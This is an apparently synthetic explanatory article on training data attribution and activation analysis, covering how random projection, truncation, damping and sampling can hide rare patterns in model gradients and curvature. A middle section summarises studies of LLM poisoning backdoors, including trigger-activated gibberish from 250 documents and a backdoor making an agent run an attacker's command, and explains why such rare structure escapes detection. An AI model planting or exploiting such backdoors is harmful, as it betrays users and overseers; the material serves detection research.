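# How compression and random projection affect what model analysis can find

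## What gets compressed when a model is analysed, and what counts as rare

Researchers who analyse a trained neural network commonly either trace its behaviour back to the training examples that produced it, which is called training data attribution, or read the numbers that the network computes internally while it processes an input. Both approaches produce more numbers than researchers can store, so they compress them first. Most compression methods keep whatever is large on average over the data. A pattern that comes from only a few training examples, or appears on only a few inputs, is small on average even if it is strong wherever it occurs. Whether the analyst can still find it depends on the compression method and on what they do with the compressed numbers.

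### Gradients, influence and activations

A language model's behaviour depends on its parameters, often billions of them. Training adjusts these to lower a loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. The per-example gradient, written g, is a vector with one entry per parameter, showing how each would have to change to lower the loss on a single training example. The query is the output or behaviour whose causes in training someone wants to find, and it has its own gradient, g′. If g and g′ point the same way, training on the example pushes the model towards the queried behaviour.

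The inner product of the two gradients is therefore a crude attribution score. Influence functions refine it by estimating how the model's behaviour on the query would change if someone removed or reweighted the training example and retrained the model, without actually retraining it. The formula is g′F⁻¹g, where F is the curvature matrix. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, trace the method to robust statistics in the 1970s and credit Koh and Liang with adapting it to machine learning in 2017.

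F has one row and one column for every parameter. In its simplest version, it is the average, over the training set, of each gradient's outer product with itself. For any direction in parameter space, F gives the mean squared size of the training gradients along that direction. Its eigenvectors are a set of perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the mean squared gradient size along its eigenvector. Multiplying a vector by the inverse of F divides the vector's component along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue. This gives less weight to directions in which, *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains, small parameter changes would strongly alter the model's predictions, and more weight to low-curvature directions, which have small eigenvalues.

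Many eigenvalues are zero or close to it. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) summarises a series of studies that found a few dominant directions and a large number with near-zero eigenvalues. Because an eigenvalue of zero can't be inverted, practitioners first add a constant λ to every eigenvalue, which is called damping. Damping also caps the weight that low-curvature directions can gain.

Influence scores are estimates, and a common check on them is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, applied it to GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They took 100 random subsets of the training data, each holding half of it, together with the losses of models retrained on each subset. For every query, the attribution method predicts how the 100 models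 will compare by adding up the scores of the examples in each subset. LDS is the rank correlation between those predictions and the real losses, averaged over queries, so a score of 1 would mean that the method always puts the 100 models in the right order. (A random half of the data keeps roughly half of any small group, which makes LDS a blunt instrument for rare structure.)

The other data researchers analyse is activations, the numbers a network computes as it turns input into output. Each layer produces one vector of activations for each token (a word or piece of a word). A single entry in a vector seldom has a clear meaning, so researchers often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, simpler network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of features. One feature might respond to legal language and another to a particular programming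 error. Most features are inactive on any given token, so the rewritten version is short as well as easier to interpret.

### Why nobody keeps everything

At half precision, the gradient of one training example takes two bytes per parameter. Heo and colleagues report gradient sizes of 162 MB for GPT-2, 16 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters, and about 62 GB for one with 32 billion. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the gradients of a million examples, a modest collection for fine-tuning, would fill 16 petabytes. The curvature matrix is even larger because its size grows with the square of the parameter count. For the same model, it has about 6 × 10¹⁹ entries.

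Recomputing gradients avoids storing them, but it requires running the whole training set through the model again whenever there are new questions. Loading stored gradients also takes time. Li and colleagues timed an existing attribution method as it scored 1,000 queries against 233,000 training examples of GPT-2. Loading the gradients took 96% of the 211 seconds, even though they were already compressed.

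Activations are smaller per item, but there are more items. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 activations per layer and token, storing all of them at half precision takes about 262 KB per token, or 262 terabytes for a billion tokens of text.

Most pipelines combine several operations to reduce these figures. Projection multiplies each long gradient by a random matrix to get a short vector that roughly preserves lengths and inner products. This usually happens as soon as the gradient is computed, so the full vector is never written to disk. Truncation keeps only the strongest directions, and can apply to a single gradient, the curvature matrix or a set of activations. Rounding reduces each remaining number to a few bits when it is stored.

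The last operation, sampling, is easier to overlook. Analysts use a sample to decide which directions are strong, estimate F, or train the SAE's dictionary, so every later step depends on what that sample happened to contain.

One variant of Heo and colleagues' method goes through all four. They estimate the curvature from 10,000 conversations. In each linear layer, they keep the 262,144 directions with the largest estimated eigenvalues, use a random projection to reduce these to at most 32,768 coordinates, and store only the sign of each coordinate and one scale per layer. (Their main version replaces the random projection with a second truncation, using another 10,000 conversations to choose the directions.) With 2,048 coordinates per layer, a gradient of the 32-billion-parameter model shrinks from 62.4 GB to 116 KB, a factor of more than 500,000.

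Samples can be much smaller than that. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026), a paper on models that handle both images and text, tests a curvature matrix built from 32 examples in a space of about 600 million dimensions. The damped inverse was numerically stable, but that stability came largely from the damping. The 32 examples contributed nothing in most directions, so the damping dominated there.

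### How rarity lowers an eigenvalue

Suppose that a share p of the training examples forms a group with a direction of its own. Every member's gradient has length a and points along a unit vector u, and no other example pushes along u at all. The value of F along u is the mean squared gradient in that direction. A share p of the examples contributes a² each and all the others contribute zero, so the mean is

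p × a² + (1 − p) × 0 = p·a².

Under these assumptions, u is an eigenvector of F with eigenvalue p·a². A group can therefore have a small eigenvalue because it has few members, even if each member has a large effect.

Now take one member of the group and compute its undamped influence on itself, or equally on another member. The inner product of the two gradients is a², and inverting F divides this by the eigenvalue:

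a² / (p·a²) = 1/p.

The gradient length has dropped out. What remains is the reciprocal of the group's share, so exact inversion gives back the weight that rarity took away. There is an intuitive reason for this. In a training set of n examples the group has np members, and removing one of them removes 1/(np) of everything that taught the model this behaviour. That is the self-influence divided by n. (Attribution methods usually leave the factor 1/n out, since it is the same for every example and does not change the ranking.)

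Two groups make this concrete, in a training set of one million examples.

| | Common group | Rare group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 200,000 | 100 |
| Share p | 0.2 | 0.0001 |
| Gradient length a | 5 | 10 |
| Self-influence without F (a²) | 25 | 100 |
| Eigenvalue (p·a²) | 5 | 0.01 |
| Undamped self-influence (1/p) | 5 | 10,000 |

The rare group's gradients are twice as long as the common group's, but its eigenvalue is 500 times smaller. Its gradients would need a length of 224 to reach an eigenvalue of 5. A method that ranks directions by eigenvalue puts the rare group far down the list, while a method that inverts F exactly scores its members 2,000 times higher than members of the common group.

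The inversion works only if the small eigenvalue is accurate. If compression adds an error of 0.01 to both eigenvalues, the common group's self-influence moves from 5 to 4.99, while the rare group's falls from 10,000 to 5,000. Sampling can also make the small eigenvalue inaccurate. A random sample of 10,000 examples contains one member of the rare group on average, but about 37% of the time it contains none, and the estimated curvature along the group's direction is then zero.

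A small eigenvalue can come from a rare group or from a faint tendency shared by many examples. A share of 0.2 with gradients of length 0.22, for example, also gives an eigenvalue of 0.01. That tendency would be spread over 200,000 examples and perhaps be of no interest, and its undamped self-influence would be only 5. Anyone who discards directions with eigenvalues below some threshold loses both the rare groups and the faint tendencies.

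The same arithmetic applies to activations. If a feature is present on a share p of tokens with strength a, and nothing else uses its direction, it contributes p·a² to the mean squared activation, and leaving it out of a reconstruction adds p·a² to the mean squared error. So "rare" can mean present in few training examples or in few inputs, and p is the share in either case. A backdoor is normally rare in both senses, because it is a behaviour planted by training that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

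### How far the rule holds in real models

The two-group example is idealised because real groups overlap. A document with unusual content is still mostly ordinary text, and much of its gradient lies along directions that other documents share. If the rare group's gradient of length 10 has a component of 8 along the common group's direction and 6 perpendicular to it, the smaller eigenvalue of F drops from 0.01 to about 0.0036, which makes the rare group harder to find by eigenvalue. The undamped self-influence, which uses the exact inverse of F, is still exactly 10,000 because the rare gradient is not a multiple of the common one.

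But exact inversion has its own problem. Hu and colleagues point out that per-example gradients in very large models are typically in general position, so the rank of F is about the number of training examples. Each example then has some component that no combination of the others can reproduce, and in effect forms a group of one. Undamped inversion would give every example a self-influence of a million and no influence on any other training example. The figure of 10,000 assumes the idealised case in which the members of a group share one direction perfectly. With real gradients, some damping is necessary to suppress the noise unique to each example, but it is difficult to do this without also suppressing small groups.

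The choice of F matters a little. Many pipelines, including the one from Heo and colleagues, compute the gradients for F with labels drawn from the model's own predictions instead of the training labels. The rule keeps its form, but a is then the typical gradient length under the model's own labels.

A closely related rule appears in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024), which studies why some training algorithms learn rare words slowly. In its toy problem, each class has its own parameters and the same loss function, and the total loss weights each class by its frequency. The curvature for each class is then exactly its frequency, which is p·a² with a equal to 1. In a simple linear classifier, where the classes do interact, curvature and class frequency were uncorrelated at the start of training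 and became correlated as the model learned. The rule therefore describes a model that has already learned to tell its groups apart.

The best evidence for large language models comes from *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025). Earlier studies had found that the loss is sharply curved around individual memorised examples, which seems to contradict the idea that rare things have low curvature. Merullo and colleagues resolve this by averaging curvature over the whole dataset. Each memorised example has sharp curvature in a different direction, so each of these directions has little curvature on average, while curvature adds up in directions that many inputs share.

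Researchers deleted low-curvature components from the weights of three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. Before the edit, the model could recite 99.9% of a set of memorised passages word for word; afterwards, it could recite 3.4%. Accuracy on the rarest kind of factual question, such as who runs a given company, fell by 78% relative to the original model. Accuracy on the most frequent kinds, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points. The ordering by frequency is approximate because the researchers took it from a related measure on an earlier model.

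Logical reasoning was almost unaffected, but scores on arithmetic-heavy tests fell to between 66% and 74% of their former level. Arithmetic is not rare in training text, so low average curvature seems to identify parts of the model with a narrow use. One reason a use can be narrow is that few training examples involve it.

### How few examples a behaviour needs

A group of 100 examples in a million matters because even much smaller shares appear able to change what a model does. Researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence of this in October 2025, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so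 the larger models got proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase preceded random gibberish into the training data. They trained 72 models, counting repeats with different random seeds and some runs with more or less clean data.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The models produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. The measure was perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. An increase of 50 already meant visible degradation, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

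The number of poisoned documents determined whether the backdoor worked, and their share of the training data hardly mattered. An eigenvalue, however, depends on the share. p falls by a factor of about 22 between the smallest and the largest model, so with gradients of the same length the backdoor's eigenvalue would fall by the same factor, even though the backdoor works about as well. If the share of tokens is used as p, the poison in the 13-billion-parameter model is about 60 times rarer than the rare group in the table, and its eigenvalue at a gradient length of 10 would be 0.00016. Larger training sets push such a group further down any ranking by average strength without making it less effective.

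Gibberish is easy to teach, and Anthropic's own account of the study left open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Souly and colleagues did not test whether these backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. A follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), found that a backdoor that makes a model run an attacker's command survived clean later training in models of up to 4 billion parameters. With 2,500 poisoned documents, 0.0005% of the corpus, the backdoor was much weaker but still present, succeeding on 1.4% of test prompts when the model had 32 attempts at each.

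## Random projection and the noise it adds to every comparison

Random projection shortens each gradient to m numbers, called a sketch, by multiplying it by a random matrix P. Unlike truncation, it does not depend on which directions are strong in the data, so on average a group of 100 training examples keeps the same share of its signal as a group of 200,000. However, it adds random noise to every comparison between two gradients, and this noise can hide a weak match from either a rare group or a common one.

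### What a projection preserves

The standard guarantee is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which applies to any n vectors and any error ε between 0 and 1. If the sketch length m is at least a constant times log(n)/ε², a suitable random matrix will, with high probability, multiply every distance between two of the vectors by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The required length does not depend on the number of parameters, so a model with 8 billion parameters does not need a longer sketch than GPT-2 for the same n and ε. Most of the theoretical case for projecting gradients rests on this lemma, as Hu, Melkonian and colleagues note in *GraSS* (2025), although it does not fully cover scores that invert a curvature matrix after projection.

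Attribution compares gradients by their inner products, not their distances. The effect on an inner product is easiest to follow when every entry of P is a random sign, divided by √m to keep lengths right. Take one row of signs, r, and two gradients x and y. The row turns each gradient into a single number, and the product of the two numbers is

(r·x)(r·y) = Σᵢ xᵢyᵢrᵢ² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ xᵢyⱼrᵢrⱼ.

Since rᵢ² is always 1, the first sum is the inner product of x and y. Every term of the second sum is as likely to be positive as negative, so that sum is zero on average. The projected inner product averages this expression over m independent rows, so it is correct on average. For gradients that are far from parallel, its typical error is about |x||y|/√m.

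The error depends on the lengths of the gradients and hardly at all on the angle between them. For gradients of length 1 and m = 4,096, it is about 0.016 (1/64), whether the true cosine is 0.3 or 0.003. *Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026), which presents a tool for recording projected gradients during training, applies the lemma to 100,000 examples at this sketch size and obtains an error of at most about 0.21 for all pairs at once. *Traceprop* describes this as a 21% distortion, but it is an absolute error in the cosine, so the bound allows a true cosine of 0.05 to be estimated as anything from −0.16 to 0.26. This bound is loose, since the largest error among the five billion pairs would normally be around 0.10.

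A Gaussian projection, whose entries follow a normal distribution, behaves the same statistically however one rotates the parameter space, so it affects low-curvature and dominant directions in the same way. But the noise comes from the whole gradient, including the part that an unusual document shares with ordinary ones, while the match may come only from the unusual part.

### Ways to build the matrix

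A dense Gaussian matrix is simple to analyse but takes a lot of memory and computation to use. For 8 billion parameters and m = 4,096, it would have 33 trillion entries and fill about 66 terabytes at half precision. A matrix of random signs needs only one bit per entry, but projecting each gradient still takes 33 trillion additions or subtractions.

Sparse projections set most entries of the projection matrix to zero. In Traceprop, each entry is zero with probability 2/3 and otherwise plus or minus √(3/m). GraSS is sparser still. Each parameter contributes to only one of the m outputs, with a random sign, so computing the projection takes one pass over the gradient regardless of m.

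Very sparse matrices can fail if a few entries dominate the gradient. Hadamard projections deal with this by spreading the gradient out first. They flip the sign of each entry at random, apply the Walsh–Hadamard transform, which mixes every entry into every other using only additions and subtractions, and then combine or keep a small part of the result. In *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape*, Schioppa (2024) found that scattered memory lookups made a classic version of this method take 9 seconds per GPT-2 gradient on Google's TPU chips. A redesign without the lookups took 0.09 seconds.

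The cheapest option skips the mixing and keeps m randomly chosen coordinates, scaled up to compensate for the missing ones.

| Projection | How each of the m numbers arises | Work per gradient with d parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian or sign | Weighted sum of all d entries | d × m |
| Hadamard | Sample or mixture of the transformed entries | About d × log d |
| Sparse, one output per parameter | Signed sum of about d/m entries | d |
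| Coordinate dropping | Copy of one entry | m |

Coordinate dropping is also correct on average over the random choice, and if both gradients are spread evenly over the parameters, its noise is the same 1/√m. It is unreliable when a match comes from only a few parameters. If 10 parameters account for the whole match and the analyst keeps 1% of coordinates, there is a 90% chance that none of the 10 is kept. The analyst then gets zero and can't tell from the result that a match was lost.

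### Searching for a weak match

Attribution is usually a search in which the analyst scores every training example against a query and looks at the highest-scoring ones. Even a small error per comparison is a problem when there are many comparisons. Suppose that all gradients have length 1, that m is 4,096, and that one training example has a true cosine of 0.05 with the query while the others are perpendicular to it.

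Each unrelated example scores about zero, plus noise of 0.016. The largest score among a million of them will typically be 4.9 times the noise, or just under 0.08, and among a billion it will be 6.1 times the noise, or near 0.10. The true match scores about 0.05, which is 3.2 times the noise. Roughly 690 of the million unrelated examples will score higher than that, as will about 690,000 of the billion.

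The sketch would need about 9,400 numbers per example to give the true match an even chance of beating every false one among a million examples, and about 15,000 among a billion. A thousand times more data thus requires a sketch only 1.6 times as long. Weaker matches need much longer sketches, because halving the cosine quadruples the required length. Finding a cosine of 0.01 among a million examples would take around 240,000 numbers per example.

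Gradients from real text are not exactly perpendicular, and analysts often skip the scaling to length 1. Without that scaling, the noise grows with gradient length, so long gradients produce larger false matches. Long gradients can also fill the top of the list even without projection. When Hu, Melkonian and colleagues searched a billion tokens for influences on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they filtered out items such as error messages and repeated words, and chose the most relevant of the top ten results by hand.

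### Why adding up a group does not average out the noise

If one member of a rare group is too weak to find, it seems natural to add up the scores of all its members. That would work if each score had its own independent error. But once the analyst has drawn P, the error for a query q and a training gradient g is

q·(PᵀP − I)g,

where I is the identity matrix. This is a fixed linear function of g, so two examples with the same gradient get exactly the same error.

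If 100 members share one direction and each has a true cosine of 0.05, their true scores add up to 5. Their errors are identical, so the error of the sum is typically 100 × 0.016 = 1.6, and the signal is still only 3.2 times the noise. If the errors were independent, the noise would be √100 × 0.016 = 0.16, and the signal would be 32 times the noise. Members of a real group share only part of their gradients, so adding their scores averages out the errors from their individual parts but leaves the shared error in place.

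False matches also come in groups. If 100 near-identical documents are unrelated to the query but their shared direction happens to get a high score, all 100 move up the list together. An analyst may take their agreement as confirmation, although all 100 high scores come from the same chance error.

Independent projections break this dependence. Averaging the scores from 25 separately drawn matrices cuts the noise by a factor of five, as much as using one sketch 25 times as long. Alternatively, the analyst can divide the training set among 100 matrices, projecting each example with one of them and the query with all 100. Group members projected with different matrices then have independent errors, and the sum over the group has noise near 0.16 without extra storage for the training set. This helps only if the analyst already has a candidate group to sum, because each individual score is as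 noisy as before. Repeating a search with a new matrix is useful in either case, since true matches should persist while most false ones change.

### Influence sketching, TRAK and preserved rankings

Random projection was first used for attribution in regression models. Cook's distance, a statistic from the 1970s, estimates how much a fitted regression would change if one data point were left out. It gives high scores to points that the model predicts badly and that lie along directions in which the data vary little, for the same reason that influence functions give more weight to low-curvature directions. In *Influence Sketching*, Wojnowicz, Cruz and colleagues (2016) put a random projection inside this calculation and applied it to more than 2 million executable files, each described by almost 100,000 features.

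Deleting a random tenth of the training files lowered the malware detector's accuracy only from 99.47% to 99.45%, while deleting the tenth with the highest influence scores lowered it to 90.24%. The most influential files were also more likely to be mislabeled, and manual inspection found malware that nobody had identified before. The scores clearly still contained real information after projection. But a tenth of the data is a large group, so the deletion test could succeed even if the method ranked many small groups wrongly.

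Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, applied projection to neural networks. They wanted to match the accuracy of methods that retrain thousands of models, using only a handful of trained models. TRAK approximates the network by a linear model whose input features are the network's gradients. It projects these features and applies a classical formula for the effect of removing one example from a logistic regression. In their tests, TRAK could match a method based on mass retraining while running 100 to 1,000 times faster. The paper also introduced LDS to compare methods on a common scale.

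*Imperfect Influence, Preserved Rankings* (Tong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of what TRAK gets right. It compares two extreme cases: a query identical to a training example and a query independent of the training set. Let n be the number of training examples and B the length of the model's true parameter vector. Without projection, the influence is about B²/n in the identical case and at most about B/n in the independent case, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors. The two influences therefore differ by a factor of at least about B, which is large in the models the paper considers. TRAK's approximations cause errors as large as the influences, but the gap between the two cases is wide enough to remain despite those errors.

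Projection narrows the gap between the identical and independent cases. Because TRAK inverts a matrix after projecting, the score in the identical case shrinks by a factor of about m/d, while the bound for the independent case shrinks by only √(m/d). The ratio between them falls from B to B√(m/d), so the method needs the sketch size m to be much larger than d/B². In a simulation with d = 200 and B² = 100, this condition requires only that m be well above 2, yet the difference between the two cases was already quite small at m = 50. The theorem shows how the required sketch size scales, but it does not give a usable minimum.

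"Preserved rankings" therefore means that very strong influences stay above negligible ones, but the order among the strong ones can change considerably. On a small image classifier, without the projection step, the approximate top-ten lists shared about 73% of their members with the true lists, and none of 100 lists had the right order. The theorem gives no guarantee for influences between the two extremes, such as that of a member of a rare group that only partly matches the query.

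### Projecting both sides of a layer

For large language models, even storing a dense projection matrix is impractical. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with LoGra, which uses the structure of linear layers. For a single token, the gradient of such a layer is the outer product of two much shorter vectors, the activations a that enter the layer and the gradient b of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for a whole text is the sum of these products over its tokens. LoGra projects a and b separately and multiplies the short results, so it never forms the full gradient.

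For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, LoGra can produce a sketch of 4,096 numbers by reducing each side to 64. The two small matrices that do this have about 524,000 entries in total, whereas an ordinary dense projection of the same layer to the same size would need 69 billion. Choe and colleagues report accuracy competitive with methods that use more computing resources.

The saving comes with more frequent extreme errors. For two single-token gradients, the inner product is (a·a′)(b·b′), and LoGra multiplies an estimate of each factor. With vectors of length 1 and 64 numbers per side, each estimate has an error of about 0.125. If both pairs of vectors are unrelated, the result is typically off by 0.125 × 0.125, or 0.016, the same as in an ordinary projection to 4,096 numbers. But the largest of a million false matches would be close to 0.2, compared with 0.08 for the ordinary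 projection.

The worse case is a match on one side only. Two tokens in similar contexts may have the same activations but unrelated output gradients, so that the true inner product is zero. The estimate is then about 1 times an error of 0.125, eight times the noise of an ordinary projection. To bring this down to 0.016, each side would need 4,096 numbers, which in this layer means no compression at all. (Summing over many tokens evens out some of the error in real gradients.)

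When the two sides are projected separately, each generally needs a size proportional to 1/ε² to keep its own error below ε. The total size is their product, so it grows as 1/ε⁴, compared with 1/ε² for an ordinary projection. The unified theory of random projection by Hu and colleagues derives these rates for damped influence scores and argues that projecting the sides separately really does cause the gap. Schioppa's measurements on GPT-2 point the same way. A related projection built from several small factors needed 16,384 numbers to reach a correlation of 0.95 with the exact inner products, while the best Hadamard-type methods needed 1,024, although the factored projection was the fastest method in the comparison.

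### What longer sketches gain in practice

Schioppa's results can also be used to check the 1/√m rule. At a correlation of 0.95, noise makes up about a tenth of the variance in the projected scores. Reaching 0.99 requires cutting the noise variance by a factor of roughly five, so under the rule the sketch should need to be roughly five times as long. Schioppa tried powers of two and needed a factor of eight, the next power up. Keeping only one layer's gradient did worse than projecting, with correlations of 0.90 for the best GPT-2 layer and 0.16 for the token embeddings.

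A correlation over all pairs mostly reflects the strong matches. At a correlation of 0.95, the true scores vary about three times as much as the noise. A match well below that range could still end up almost anywhere in the list.

Hu, Melkonian and colleagues measured how sketch size affects LDS by fine-tuning GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles and computing influence scores with sketches of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 numbers per linear layer. Their own method for linear layers, a variant of GraSS, combines two kinds of projection. For a sketch of 4,096 numbers, it keeps 128 random coordinates on each side of the layer, multiplies every pair across the two sides to get 16,384 products, and reduces these with a sparse projection.

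| LDS on GPT-2, by sketch size per layer | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoGra | 0.119 | 0.182 | 0.234 |
| GraSS variant with random coordinates | 0.113 | 0.178 | 0.236 |
| Random coordinates only | 0.103 | 0.148 | 0.239 |

LDS roughly doubled for every method when the compressed size rose from 256 to 4,096 numbers per layer, an increase that should cut the noise of an ordinary projection by a factor of four. LDS was still rising at 4,096, so that size was probably too small even for the broad effects LDS measures. At that size, the GraSS variant compressed the gradients in 6 seconds, compared with 22 for LoGra. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compression ran more than twice as fast, but the whole process of computing and saving gradients sped up by only about 17%.

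Dropping coordinates did surprisingly well, and Hu, Melkonian and colleagues say the reason is still largely unexplored. Zhang and Amiri (2025), in *Toward Efficient Influence Function*, also found that it scored within 0.01 of Gaussian projection on eight tests of finding mislabelled examples. They also prove a smaller upper bound on its error, but acknowledge that their bounds may be loose, so its actual error may not be smaller. But on a transformer trained on piano music, dropping coordinates gave an LDS of 0.15 with 8,192 numbers, while a Hadamard projection of the same size reached 0.40.

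Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, propose scores that depend on when in training an example appeared. On GPT-2, they ranked examples using sketches of 256, 1,024 and 2,304 numbers per layer and compared the rankings with those from 4,096. Their scores stayed closer to the 4,096-number ranking than LoGra's did. They had no unprojected scores to compare with, so this shows how stable the rankings are, but not whether they are correct.

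Most attribution tools go through the training set again after training. Traceprop avoids this second pass by projecting both sides of each layer and storing the result during training. When Nautival fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model through small added layers, this lengthened training by 2.6%, compared with 10.7% for the best configuration of LoGra's software run in the same way. At 6.9 billion parameters, Traceprop lengthened training by 11.3% and LoGra's software by 27.0%.

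The two tools reached nearly the same LDS, 0.641 and 0.639, on a small transformer trained from scratch, with sketches of only 8 by 8 numbers per layer. But on a pretrained model with 160 million parameters, no method could be distinguished from the noise in the evaluation. Nautival also planted a backdoor and tried to find the training examples responsible for it. Comparing the model's internal activations worked better than any gradient score, though Nautival omitted the exact figures because the run had failed one of its checks.

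## Inverting the curvature after projection: rank, damping and rare directions

At full size, the curvature matrix F is far too large to invert, so many pipelines project it along with the gradients. Instead of g′F⁻¹g, they compute

(Pg′) · (PFPᵀ)⁻¹(Pg),

where PFPᵀ has only m rows and m columns. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that the sketches Pg and Pg′ have roughly the right lengths and distances, but it says nothing about this formula. An error that is tiny next to the large eigenvalues of F can be huge next to the small ones, and inversion magnifies it. The unified theory by Hu and colleagues works out how long a sketch must be to preserve the scores themselves.

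### Why preserving lengths is not enough

In the running example, the common group has gradients of length 5 and an eigenvalue of 5, while the rare group has gradients of length 10 and an eigenvalue of 0.01. As an extreme case, suppose the sketch reduces each gradient to one number, the sum of its components along the two groups' directions. Every gradient keeps its length, but the two directions now share one coordinate, whose curvature is 5 + 0.01 = 5.01. A rare member's self-influence falls from 10,000 to about 20 (100/5.01), while a common member's barely changes, from 5 to 4.99.

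Suppose instead that the sketch has two numbers, one for each direction, but halves the component along the rare one. The rare gradients shrink in length from 10 to 5, but their eigenvalue also shrinks, from 0.01 to 0.0025, so the score is still 25/0.0025 = 10,000. Without damping, then, accurate scores depend on the sketch keeping the directions separate, not on how well it preserves lengths.

The span of F is the set of all vectors one can build by adding multiples of the training gradients. Hu and colleagues prove that the projected, undamped score equals the original for every pair of vectors in this span if and only if P sends no nonzero vector in the span to zero. This requires m to be at least the rank of F, the number of independent directions in the span.

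If m is smaller than the rank, P maps some nonzero vector v in the span to zero. The true self-influence of v is positive, but its projected self-influence is zero, so no bound on the relative error can hold for all vectors. If P maps no nonzero vector in the span to zero, it only changes the gradients' coordinates. F changes with them, and the inverse cancels the change, as it did when the sketch halved the rare direction.

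In very large models, the rank is about the number of training examples. With a million examples, each would need a million numbers, for a total of 2 terabytes at half precision, and the projected curvature matrix would take another 2 terabytes. The score that this storage would preserve is of little use, because undamped inversion treats each example as its own group.

### What damping does to a rare group

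For a group with a direction of its own and an eigenvalue σ, damping multiplies the undamped self-influence by σ/(σ + λ). With λ = 0.1, this factor is 0.98 for the common group, whose score falls from 5 to 4.9, and 0.09 for the rare group, whose score falls from 10,000 to 909. The ratio of a rare member's score to a common member's therefore drops from 2,000 to 185. As λ grows without limit, it approaches 4, the value we get by comparing gradients without inverting the curvature.

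*Steering by Influence*, drawing on work from 2022, gives this shrinkage an exact meaning. The damped score predicts the effect of giving a training example more weight and adjusting the model while keeping its parameters close to their trained values. Along the common direction, the curvature of the loss limits movement much more than this restriction does. Along the rare direction, the restriction is ten times stronger than the curvature, so the parameters move only 9% as far as they would without it.

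Damping also reduces noise. Suppose an ordinary example's gradient has a part of length 5 that no other example shares. In a training set of a million examples, this part has an eigenvalue of 0.000025, and undamped inversion gives it a self-influence of one million, a hundred times that of a rare group member. With λ = 0.1, it drops to 250, below the rare member's 909. Some damping therefore makes a rare group easier to distinguish from noise, even though it reduces the group's lead over common ones.

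Low-curvature directions contain more than noise. In a layer of OLMo-2 7B, Merullo and colleagues found that memorised text activated the lowest-curvature half of the directions 23% more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the highest-curvature tenth 26% more strongly.

### Effective dimension and the size of the sketch

The effective dimension, written d_λ, adds up the share of its score that each direction keeps after damping:

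d_λ = Σ σ/(σ + λ).

The common direction contributes 0.98 to the effective dimension and the rare direction 0.09. A thousand such rare groups, each with its own direction, would add 1,000 to the rank but only 91 to the effective dimension.

The second theorem from Hu and colleagues replaces the rank with this smaller number. If m is at least a constant times d_λ/ε², plus a term for the desired level of confidence, then with high probability every pair of gradients in the span satisfies

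|projected damped score − damped score| ≤ ε × √(gF⁻¹g) × √(g′F⁻¹g′).

The two square roots contain the undamped self-influences of g and g′. When a gradient is compared with itself, the permitted error is ε times its undamped self-influence.

The theorem works because the sketch only has to approximate F + λI, where I is the identity matrix, and λ dominates this sum along weak directions. Suppose that projection doubles the rare group's eigenvalue from 0.01 to 0.02. Without damping, its self-influence would halve, from 10,000 to 5,000. With λ = 0.1, the sum rises only from 0.11 to 0.12, and the damped score falls by 8%, from 909 to 833. An older approach to the proof requires the sketch to preserve every direction of F, even the weakest, to within a factor of 1 ± ε, so it again needs a sketch size proportional to the rank.

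Hu and colleagues also prove that the dependence on d_λ/ε² is unavoidable in the worst case. For some curvature matrices, a much shorter Gaussian sketch gives errors of order ε with constant probability.

The bound is weak for rare groups because it measures a damped score's error against an undamped score. The table shows the bound for the running example with ε = 0.1.

| | Common group | Rare group |
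|---|---|---|
| Undamped self-influence | 5 | 10,000 |
| Self-influence with λ = 0.1 | 4.9 | 909 |
| Share kept | 98% | 9% |
| Error the theorem allows | 0.5 | 1,000 |
| Allowed error relative to the damped score | 10% | 110% |

The theorem guarantees a usable score for the common group, but for the rare group it permits an error larger than the score itself. Guaranteeing 10% accuracy for the rare group as well would require dividing ε by 11, which makes the sketch 121 times as long.

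These percentages come from a worst-case bound, not from measurements. Real errors can be much smaller, because the theorem covers every pair of gradients in the span at once, including artificial ones that happen to align with the projection's largest errors.

### A short sketch acts like extra damping

For the typical error, a better guide is LeJeune, Patil and colleagues (2022), in *Asymptotics of the Sketched Pseudoinverse*. They study large matrices whose sketch size grows in proportion to their original size. In this limit, inverting a sketched matrix with damping λ gives the same result as inverting the original matrix with a larger damping μ, where

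μ = λ + μ × d_μ/m.

Here d_μ is the effective dimension at the new damping. In one simulation, a third of the eigenvalues were 0, a third were 1 and a third were 2. A sketch with 80% of the original dimensions and λ = 1 behaved as if the damping were 1.63.

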